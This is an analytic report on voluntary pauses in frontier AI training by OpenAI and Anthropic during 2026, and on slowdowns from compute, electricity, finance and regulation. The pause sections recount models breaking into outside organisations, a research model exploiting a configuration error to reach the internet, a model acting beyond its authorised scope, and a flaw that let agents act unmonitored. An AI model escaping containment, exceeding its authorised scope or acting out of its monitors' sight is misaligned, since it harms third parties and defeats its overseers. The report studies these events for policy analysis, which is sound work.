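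President Trump has refused to slow AI down. In late September 2026 he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" the technology. Earlier that month, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, had estimated the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

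The administration's actions have been less consistent. After Anthropic revealed in April what its Mythos model could do to insecure software, the White House began to act as a gatekeeper for new models. According to Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, it took one of them, Claude Fable, offline. A company that expects the government to hold up its release loses less by delaying voluntarily, and its American rivals may face the same wait.

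On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on the subject. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It doesn't limit the pace of development, so this report doesn't count it as deliberate coordination. Auditors could make restraint easier if they gave each company some assurance about the others, but the accord has not removed the incentive to lead. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic said afterwards that "you can't do safety from second place".

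After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced on 25 September that the United States and China would open a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the China–US AI Dialogue. The two governments planned their next exchange for November at the latest. Neither had announced any limit on AI development when they agreed to these talks. If the channel works, it could still affect uncoordinated pauses, because a government that learns quickly about an accident abroad can warn its own developers before they repeat it.

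## The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their frontier work at least five times between July and November 2026, despite competitive pressure. Each company presented its stops as its own decisions, and neither announced an agreement with a rival about when to stop or restart.

| Pause | Reason the company gave | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | July's hacking incident and Astra's possible cyber skills | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run |
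| Anthropic, summer | Better alignment and security | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A model reached the internet | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour by GPT-6.1 Astra | That model's release | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, November | A higher standard of alignment and security | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks |

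### OpenAI in August

The August pause resulted from the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or reach the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It later set up a more restricted and secure way to run code and checked each job before letting it resume.

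On 7 August OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (Fiegerman, 2026) reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra wherever security fell short of its new requirements. The same day, Altman posted that OpenAI needed a little longer to release the model safely, "but hopefully not too long". Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* described the pause as one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model's development over security.

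On 18 August, OpenAI announced the two-week halt in reinforcement learning and cited both Astra and the Hugging Face incident as background. Staff had used the two weeks to strengthen the training environments and attack them to find weaknesses. Some Astra training continued because it already met the new standards. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into secure environments first. Greg Brockman, the company's president, later said that it had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

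OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, 27 days after Altman asked for a little more time.

Some of the burden outlasted the halt, because OpenAI now monitors far more of what its models do with tools during training and testing. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Help Net Security puts the extra computing at an estimated 20% of what the monitored work uses. The Institute for Progress figures in the previous section imply that doubling computing power is worth about 3.3 months of progress. At that rate, needing 20% more computing for all of its work would cause OpenAI a one-time delay of a little under a month. The actual delay is shorter because OpenAI monitors only part of its work.

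Other developers kept releasing models. Elon Musk's company put out Grok 4.6 on 12 August, as 9to5Mac reported, and DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V4 Flash model on 21 August, according to Bloomberg.

### Anthropic in the summer

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations. Its staff found the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A month later, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a simulated setting where a model practises tasks and earns rewards.

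How much this slowed Anthropic depends on how much of its training used the environments it switched off. Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after the post.

Anthropic and OpenAI were probably both holding back some reinforcement learning in August. This is the closest thing in 2026 to the tacit restraint Siegler thought he saw. But each company had just learned that its own models had broken into other people's systems, which is enough to explain both decisions.

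### OpenAI in September

OpenAI's next pause covered more of its work. On 20 September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company contained the incident, then stopped training, evaluation and tool-using work for its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

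OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services. OpenAI fixed these and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had also conducted a pilot review inside OpenAI earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

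The halt became public within about five days, but OpenAI did not disclose until 23 October that training had resumed. A rival that held back in response would have kept waiting for three weeks after OpenAI had resumed. Restraint is still possible with a lag that short in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the delay would make a rival less willing to rely on the next announcement.

No rival is known to have held back. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed.

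OpenAI also decided during this halt not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned a public release in October and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Customers could still buy the original GPT-6 Astra. Shelving a release slows sales more than research, because the developer keeps what it learned from making the model.

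### Anthropic's next model

Anthropic's delay is the only one of the five that affected pre-training. The company postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time, and that the delay was not a response to an incident or a credible concern about one.

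Anthropic is using the time to move staff to alignment, security and monitoring. It had already transferred dozens of technical employees, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The company has also built restricted computing clusters to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

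Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei concedes that they will make up some but not all of the lost time. He also says that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, adds that the pause will last until the company gets better at flagging misuse. Models already on sale remain available.

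Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google can't have been responding to Anthropic's delay, because Amodei did not announce it until 30 November.

### What the two companies asked for

Amodei announced the delay in an essay devoted mainly to legislation, and proposed five elements for a federal law:

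- Companies would assess the risks of a model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it, and would report serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and a regulator could block those it found too dangerous.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of employees, much as bank supervisors do.
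- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful new model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait.
- The law would slow the frontier itself, either by limiting the computing power spent on capabilities or by blocking models that reach set thresholds without matching safety measures.

For the last of these, Amodei prefers thresholds set by a regulator, according to UA.News. He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply.

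A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise in steps. A company would have to show that it had dealt with the risks of one level before moving to the next, starting with the risk that people can't see or understand what a model is doing.

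OpenAI proposes to measure capability partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Laboratories would need a common measure before a shared limit could work.

The two companies differ most on enforcement. Amodei wants Congress to pass a law. OpenAI wants the industry to agree on safety standards, but UA.News notes that OpenAI doesn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke them. In September, Altman had said that companies should begin without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption, and that OpenAI would most clearly need government help with international coordination. He added, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'" (The Free Press Journal's *'We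 Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

Both companies have just paused alone, yet they still ask for common rules. OpenAI gives much the same reason Anthropic gave in February, that a careful company falls behind careless ones. It falls further behind with each week of delay, so a company may tolerate pausing alone for two weeks but want a law before it pauses for two months.

Amodei thinks good practice can spread without a law, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

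OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators in September. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but finds that neither company has given evaluators the same access as employees, because both have trade secrets to protect. OpenAI responded to the delay with proposals rather than a delay of its own. Companies can apparently copy an easy practice within days, but the wish to impress recruits may not be enough to make them copy one that requires a bigger sacrifice, such as a delay.

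Amodei's reasons for rejecting a general pause also suggest what he would do if everyone else stopped. He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI brings great benefits, and that Anthropic can build it safely. A pause that included China would address only the first of these reasons. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that covered every relevant party, and presumes that he would not. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic is not simply waiting for its rivals to stop, as a player in an assurance game would be.

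### Whether anyone else slowed down

The releases of August to November show that rivals kept selling new models. They are weaker evidence about training, because a company may release a model months after doing most of the work. Google could have slowed or sped up its training in September and still launched four models that autumn. No outsider has published the figures needed to tell which happened.

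The incidents provide a better test. Unlike Waymo after its rivals' accidents, AI developers in 2026 had every reason to know that their own models shared the weakness. Meta disclosed in August that its model had broken into another company's systems during a test, and Google disclosed three such cases in September. All four developers had seen their own models get out of a test, yet only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have stopped training work. Google kept releasing models, even though its own Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement" (AI that helps to build better AI).

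The chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon both said publicly that they were comfortable with others leading at the frontier, as Siegler noted in August. Siegler attributes this more relaxed attitude mostly to complaints about cost and computing power. But both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic and still have teams trying to build frontier models.

Measures of capability show no slowdown. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into its Capabilities Index. The best score on the index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, slightly above the 14 a year that Epoch measured for the period since September 2024.

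However, the index could not have detected pauses this short. It rises by 14 points a year, so an 11-day halt would leave it about 0.4 points lower than it would otherwise have been, even if the company made no progress during the halt and never caught up. One older model's score differs by the same amount between two editions of Epoch's table. A six-week delay would make a difference of 1.6 points, and in Anthropic's case the effect would not appear until the company finished its next model in 2027. A six-month halt across the frontier would make a difference of 7 points, which the index would show clearly.

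METR has produced the most direct evidence on the speed of AI development inside a company. Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff, and they estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They believed that help from AI accounted for much of the speedup, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR reported this a few weeks before Amodei's essay, so the summer suspension had not prevented the acceleration.

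By the same estimate, the new delay is small compared with the speedup. If Anthropic kept up the doubled pace but lost six weeks of the coming year completely, it would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as in 92 weeks at the old pace, which is 77% more than in a full year at the old pace.

### Why the companies stopped

If fear of what AI might do has already led two companies to stop on their own, more frightening systems might lead them to stop for longer. Sceptics think the pauses were either routine repairs or public relations. The details of the five cases best fit routine repairs, and game theory helps to explain why such repairs provide little evidence about longer pauses.

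In the earlier payoff tables, a developer suffered the expected loss *d* whether or not it stopped, as long as its rival kept racing. But most of the dangers behind the 2026 pauses fell mainly on the developer that ignored them. When OpenAI's agents break into another organisation, OpenAI is responsible, and by October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. If thieves copy Anthropic's model weights, Anthropic loses its most valuable asset. A company can remove these risks by stopping, whatever its rivals do.

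Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer loses 1 unit for each week it halts, and that running a faulty training environment gives it an expected loss of 3 units a week, which nobody else would share. If the repair takes two weeks, the developer loses 2 units by halting but avoids an expected loss of 6, so it halts even if every rival carries on. After the repair, it would still lose 1 unit for each further week it halted but would no longer avoid any loss of its own, so it restarts, even if the danger to the rest of the world is as great as before.

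The two OpenAI training halts followed this pattern. Each began with a containment failure and ended when the company was satisfied with the repair. Self-interest therefore produces pauses, but they last only about as long as the repairs. Anthropic's delay fits the pattern less well because the company is also trying to improve alignment, which has no obvious end point. Better alignment has commercial value too, but much of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

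In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is suspicious of the motives behind calls to slow down. He accepts that competition creates a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for slower development, and that it was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. He does not think the industry should police itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules written around the leading laboratories would protect them from new competitors. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after calling for slower progress.

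These objections weaken the companies' claims to be acting for the public good, but they don't show that the pauses were empty. OpenAI said nothing for three weeks about the end of its September halt, which would be odd if the halt were a publicity exercise. A company that moves more than 100 people off capabilities work also loses some progress every month. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by UA.News, disputes the charge of regulatory capture, in which a company writes rules to hurt its competitors. He says real capture takes years and mostly happens out of sight, while the argument over AI is public and the public is wary of the industry.

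Investors were not alarmed, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on 30 November, eleven days after the company's stock market debut. The rise may have been partly a recovery, because the company's value had reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading before settling at around $1.3 trillion, and AI shares in general had sold off heavily. Investors were also reacting to a long essay about regulation that might favour large companies.

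The market's response suggests that shareholders will not automatically punish a short delay, which is good news for anyone who hopes that companies will pause again. It also makes the announcement weaker evidence that Anthropic made a sacrifice. Anthropic announced the delay after selling shares to investors, which suggests that it was not trying to impress them with its caution, but it may have waited because it expected the news to frighten them.

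### From six weeks to six months

Short pauses by single developers will probably happen again. There were at least five in the first eleven months of 2026. If they came independently at an average of only two a year, there would be an 86% chance of at least one in 2027. (They are not fully independent, since the same few incidents contributed to several of them, so the true figure is somewhat lower.)

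These cases are a poor guide to a long frontier-wide pause. Anthropic's planned delay, the longest with a stated length, is six weeks, which is less than a quarter of six months. OpenAI's two halts in reinforcement learning totaled 25 days. The length depended on how long the problem took to fix, so a forecaster can't extrapolate to six months by assuming that a somewhat worse incident would produce a somewhat longer pause. If a developer found a danger that nobody knew how to fix, it would have to stay stopped indefinitely or restart with the problem unsolved, a choice no company publicly faced in 2026.

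Neither company saw a rival pull far ahead while it was stopped, either. OpenAI resumed within two weeks both times. Anthropic has delayed the start of a training run that would not have produced a model for customers until 2027, so the delay has hardly begun to hurt it. The cases also involve only two developers, both American and both with leaders who often talk about catastrophic risk, so they don't show how DeepSeek or Musk's company would behave.

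Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he now believes somebody can, or how he would find out that he was wrong. Anthropic will face a smaller test in January if its alignment work is behind schedule and OpenAI or Google has just released a better model. It will then have to decide whether to keep its promise to extend the delay.

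## Slowdowns that nobody chose

Progress could also slow even if every developer is trying to go faster. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and much of the models' improvement came from that growth. Developers cannot keep increasing their chips, electricity and spending at that rate forever.

### From computing power to progress

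*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in computing power would affect METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. In the paper's model, the time horizon depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Improving algorithms takes experiments, which also need computing power, so slower growth in computing power slows algorithmic progress too. If the growth rate of computing power halves in this model, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

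Suppose that a developer's computing power grows fourfold a year and its time horizon doubles every four months. If the growth rate halved, so that computing power doubled once a year instead of twice, the time horizon would double every eight months. A system that can handle 16-hour tasks needs about 3.4 doublings to handle a month of work (167 hours), so it would get there in 27 months instead of 13 or 14.

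The evidence for this relationship is reasonable but thin. OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore also compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose algorithms barely differ across sizes. A tenfold increase in training compute had a similar proportional effect on the time horizon in both families, though the gains were slightly smaller among the largest models.

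OpenAI's own spending forecasts, as the press reported them in September 2025, imply slower growth from about 2028. Under those forecasts, the model projects that month-long tasks at 50% reliability will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. If the tailing-off is real, the delays are even longer, and even week-long tasks arrive seven years late instead of two.

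Those dates are probably too late. The paper extrapolates from a time horizon that doubled every seven months, and Redwood Research has since put the doubling time at about three months. OpenAI is also raising its spending faster than it was when the forecasts leaked. But the size of the delay is more informative than the date, and a faster developer still loses half its speed if the model is right.

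### Whether algorithms could make up the difference

The model may be wrong about how algorithms improve. If they kept improving at their present rate regardless of computing power, halving the growth of computing power would slow the growth of the time horizon by only about a quarter. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers as a second input to algorithmic progress, the slowdown was about 45%.

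AI systems could add far more research labour than companies can hire. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. Research labour, human and artificial together, would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year under the paper's formula to offset a fall in computing growth from fourfold to twofold a year. That is fast, but conceivable if software can do the work. However, AI systems doing research would need the same scarce chips as the experiments, and the formula may exaggerate how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing for experiments.

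In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research group Forethought considers the extreme case, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without new hardware. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note, but thinks there is a good chance that limited computing power would not slow this process. Whitfill and colleagues rule this case out by assumption, so their results are not evidence against it.

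The strongest objection to every forecast of a slowdown below is that automated research could make up for a shortage of chips. If it did, the shortage would provide no extra time for safety work. It would also push companies to rely more heavily on AI systems that nobody is yet sure they can control.

### Electricity

Epoch AI concluded in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* that developers could probably train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by 2030. That is about 400 times the largest run Epoch has identified, which produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year, developers would reach that size in the spring of 2029. Power and chips were the tightest of the physical limits Epoch examined.

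The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest sites now draw about 1 gigawatt (GW), as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and the record would pass 5 GW in 2028 if that trend continued. In a study reported by The Decoder, Epoch expected local power supplies to support training runs of only 1 to 5 GW by 2030. The largest machine would need 9 GW that year on the trend in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers*. Local power would therefore start to limit single sites in about 2028, or sooner if the limit is below 5 GW.

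Developers can get round that limit by spreading a training run over several sites. Google did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did it for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Epoch's study estimated that distributed runs could draw on 2 to 45 GW by 2030. That wide range reflects how uncertain the power limit is. Companies can also serve customers from wherever there is spare electricity and keep the best sites for training.

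Training time is another limit. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2020, but Epoch thinks runs much longer than a year are unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall from 4.8-fold a year to about 2.8-fold, unless developers added computing capacity faster to compensate.

None of this would stop a data centre that already has power. An electricity shortage would slow frontier development gradually, and developers would see it coming years ahead. Safety researchers would gain some time, because they need less electricity than developers training ever-larger models.

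### Chips and memory

The world's supply of AI chips is still growing quickly, though more slowly than the leading companies' use of them. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The main bottlenecks are advanced packaging, which joins a chip's parts, and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data.

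OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world's supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the two companies had 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing power. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. If both companies grew at that rate from a combined 20% share while the world's total grew 2.5-fold a year, they would have 80% by the end of 2028. Epoch's own illustration assumes that the world's total grows threefold a year, and it reaches the same share in 2030.

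After that, they could grow only as fast as the factories. A fall from fourfold to 2.5-fold growth would cut the growth rate by about a third, so by Whitfill and colleagues' rule a time horizon that had doubled every four months would double every six. Each tenfold gain would then take 20 months instead of 13. Safety researchers would have about seven extra months each time, but development would be far from a halt. Epoch sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because chips would keep improving and companies can train new models on the machines they have.

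AI companies run experiments on the same chips they use to serve customers, so a company short of chips must choose between research and paying users. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying users were running into usage limits and outages in the spring of 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. So far, companies short of chips have been able to rent more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year.

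Building more factories takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, gives these estimates of how long a developer must wait at each scale of investment:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
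| An upgraded chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors will want to see the return on one stage before they pay for the next, so longer waits mean slower growth. Epoch's best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from 2030 to about 2035.

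The slowdown Epoch predicted has not appeared yet, although the longest delays, for new chip factories, are still to come. OpenAI's spending on computing was growing 2.2-fold a year when Epoch made the forecast, and OpenAI's president later testified that it would triple in 2026. Builders have also beaten the usual schedules, with xAI finishing its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Investors paid for the current round of spending without waiting for proof of returns.

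### Money and the patience of investors

The companies that own most of the world's data centres now put almost all the cash their businesses produce into capital spending. That spending is growing about 70% a year at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, while their cash from operations grows 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. On those trends, capital spending would exceed operating cash in about the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026), an investment site, says it did so in the second quarter. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

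These companies are still very profitable and can borrow or sell shares, as Alphabet did when it raised $85 billion in equity. It is less clear how long others will keep lending to them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looks at Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Lenders have since committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease, and $15.2 billion for five data centres.

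Most of the lenders wanted protection. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Google gave similar support for the data centres. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for 2027. But the arrangement moves the risk to suppliers that profit from the boom. If the boom ended, Broadcom would lose orders and have to pay out on its guarantees at the same time.

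Executives from companies that rent out computing capacity told The Information that capital is already the main bottleneck, though they have an interest in attracting more of it. Their argument is stronger for the end of the decade, when data centres may need nearly $7 trillion in total investment.

Epoch's arithmetic suggests when a lack of money would begin to limit growth. Once the leading developers have most of the world's chips, fourfold growth would require total spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to at least $8 trillion in 2030, or about 6% of world output. Investors would pay that only if AI had already begun to speed up the whole economy. Otherwise growth has to slow at some point between 2028 and 2030, even without a panic.

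Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic and argues that the main trends could all continue until the end of the decade, though it lists investor sentiment, chips and energy among the most credible reasons they might not.

### Smaller returns from each increase

Even if developers keep multiplying their computing power, each increase may improve their models less. Toby Ord argues this mainly about reinforcement learning. He estimates from OpenAI's published charts that raising a model's score on a mathematics contest from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Letting the model think for longer achieves the same gain with 100 times as much computing power, but the developer pays for that every time someone uses the model.

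Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because developers started with so little of it. When reinforcement learning is 1% of the cost of training a model, a tenfold increase hardly affects the total. Once it costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord thought developers had roughly one cheap tenfold increase left, and enough chips for another after that. He therefore predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026".

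He also asks, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, whether longer time horizons merely reflect more spending on each task. Redwood Research says they don't, because time horizons still doubled about every three months when it limited an AI system's spending on each task to 1/32 of what a human would cost. This is strong evidence against the cost argument, at least for software.

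Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts much of Ord's analysis but argues that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that developers have probably learned to do it more efficiently since the models he studied. It also argues that the price of any given level of capability falls quickly, so a capability that is prohibitively expensive one year may cost very little two years later.

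Ord's forecast is for 2027 and after, so the steady capability trend of 2026 doesn't refute it. His best remaining point is that reinforcement learning works where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Those subjects also have the most benchmarks, so a slowdown elsewhere could go unnoticed for some time.

Pre-training may run short of text. The post *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ operations, a plausible size for 2026, would need 400 trillion tokens (word fragments) to be trained most efficiently. Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web pages, holds about 240 trillion before filtering. Developers can repeat the same text about five times with little loss, which by the post's rule would be enough for a training run nine times larger. At the recent rate of growth, runs would reach that size in less than a year and a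 half. Video, synthetic text and practice tasks could extend the limit, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

Diminishing returns would slow every developer, even one with unlimited money, and could last for years. That makes them the best candidate for a frontier-wide slowdown that gives safety research time to catch up. They would not cause a pause, because companies would still have to release better models than their rivals.

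### Governments with other aims

Texas has paused grid approvals for new data centres. The state matters to frontier AI because it has cheap land, plenty of gas and wind power, and its own electricity grid. Two of the five data centres in Anthropic's building programme, Barber Lake and Abernathy, are in Texas and account for 375 of its 1,428 megawatts (26%).

A pause in approvals, however, would leave existing data centres running and let sites with completed grid connections carry on. Its effect would appear two or three years later, when fewer new data centres would open. Even if it held back a quarter of the world's new capacity for a year, which is far more than Texas alone is likely to account for, the industry would end up less than four months behind at 2.5-fold growth.

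Many American towns and counties have imposed moratoria on data centres, usually because residents worry about electricity bills, water and noise. St Charles in Missouri banned new ones for a year in August 2025. Such bans affect very little frontier computing. Epoch's database covers 86 large sites that hold about 44% of the world's AI computing power, so the average site holds about half a percent of the world total. A developer that loses a site can usually build elsewhere. When Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, many builders moved to neighbouring Malaysia.

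A state moratorium would cover a larger area, but one in Tennessee, which has the largest site in Epoch's database, would leave that site running unless the law also applied to existing buildings. A nationwide US ban would have a far greater effect. Senator Sanders called for one in December 2025, partly to give society time to deal with AI, but a law passed for that reason would count as deliberate coordination.

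Courts and regulators have so far deprived developers of money or customers, but not of the capacity to train models. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books, about two weeks of its current spending on computing. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal. In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator made OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about a month, but training continued elsewhere. An order to destroy a model would hurt a developer much more. The New York Times has asked for such an order in its copyright case against OpenAI, but even that would set back one company and help its rivals.

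None of these measures comes close to a frontier-wide pause. The delays they cause are also not very useful for safety work, because nobody can predict when they will come, and company lawyers will probably use more of the time than safety researchers will.

### A financial crash

A crash could cut spending much faster than the gradual limits above. Investors and governments have lost patience with AI before, in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. Each time, funding stayed low for years, and progress slowed even though nobody had decided that AI was dangerous.

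This time, companies would still have the chips they have already bought. Epoch's estimates imply that manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, about 13 million of them that year. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, the total is now about 53 million. The table gives a rough estimate of how much difference these chips would make, assuming that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year and that no chips wear out.

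| Spending on chips in 2027 | Added (million H100-equivalents) | Total at year's end | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues on trend | 83 | 137 | 2.6-fold |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 43 | 97 | 1.8-fold |
| Falls by half | 22 | 75 | 1.4-fold |
| Falls by 90% | 4 | 58 | 1.1-fold |
| Stops, with no chips for sale | 0 | 53 | None |

If spending fell by half, computing power would grow at a little over a third of its trend rate. Progress would eventually slow in the same proportion, according to Whitfill and colleagues' rule. A crash of that size would cause the largest slowdown of the AI boom, but it would not cause a pause.

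OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power and owe large payments for years to come, so either could fail if investors stopped funding it. But others would use the machines. If Anthropic defaulted on its chip leases, Broadcom could take over the leases or arrange to sell the equipment. Google and Meta pay for much of their AI work from advertising, so they could continue developing AI, though more slowly, and hire their rivals' researchers.

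A crash would delay dangerous capabilities, possibly by years. Safety research might not benefit as much as the length of the delay suggests, because a company at risk of failing will keep the teams that bring in revenue. The benefit would depend largely on whether governments and charities took on the safety researchers who lost their jobs.

### A conflict over Taiwan

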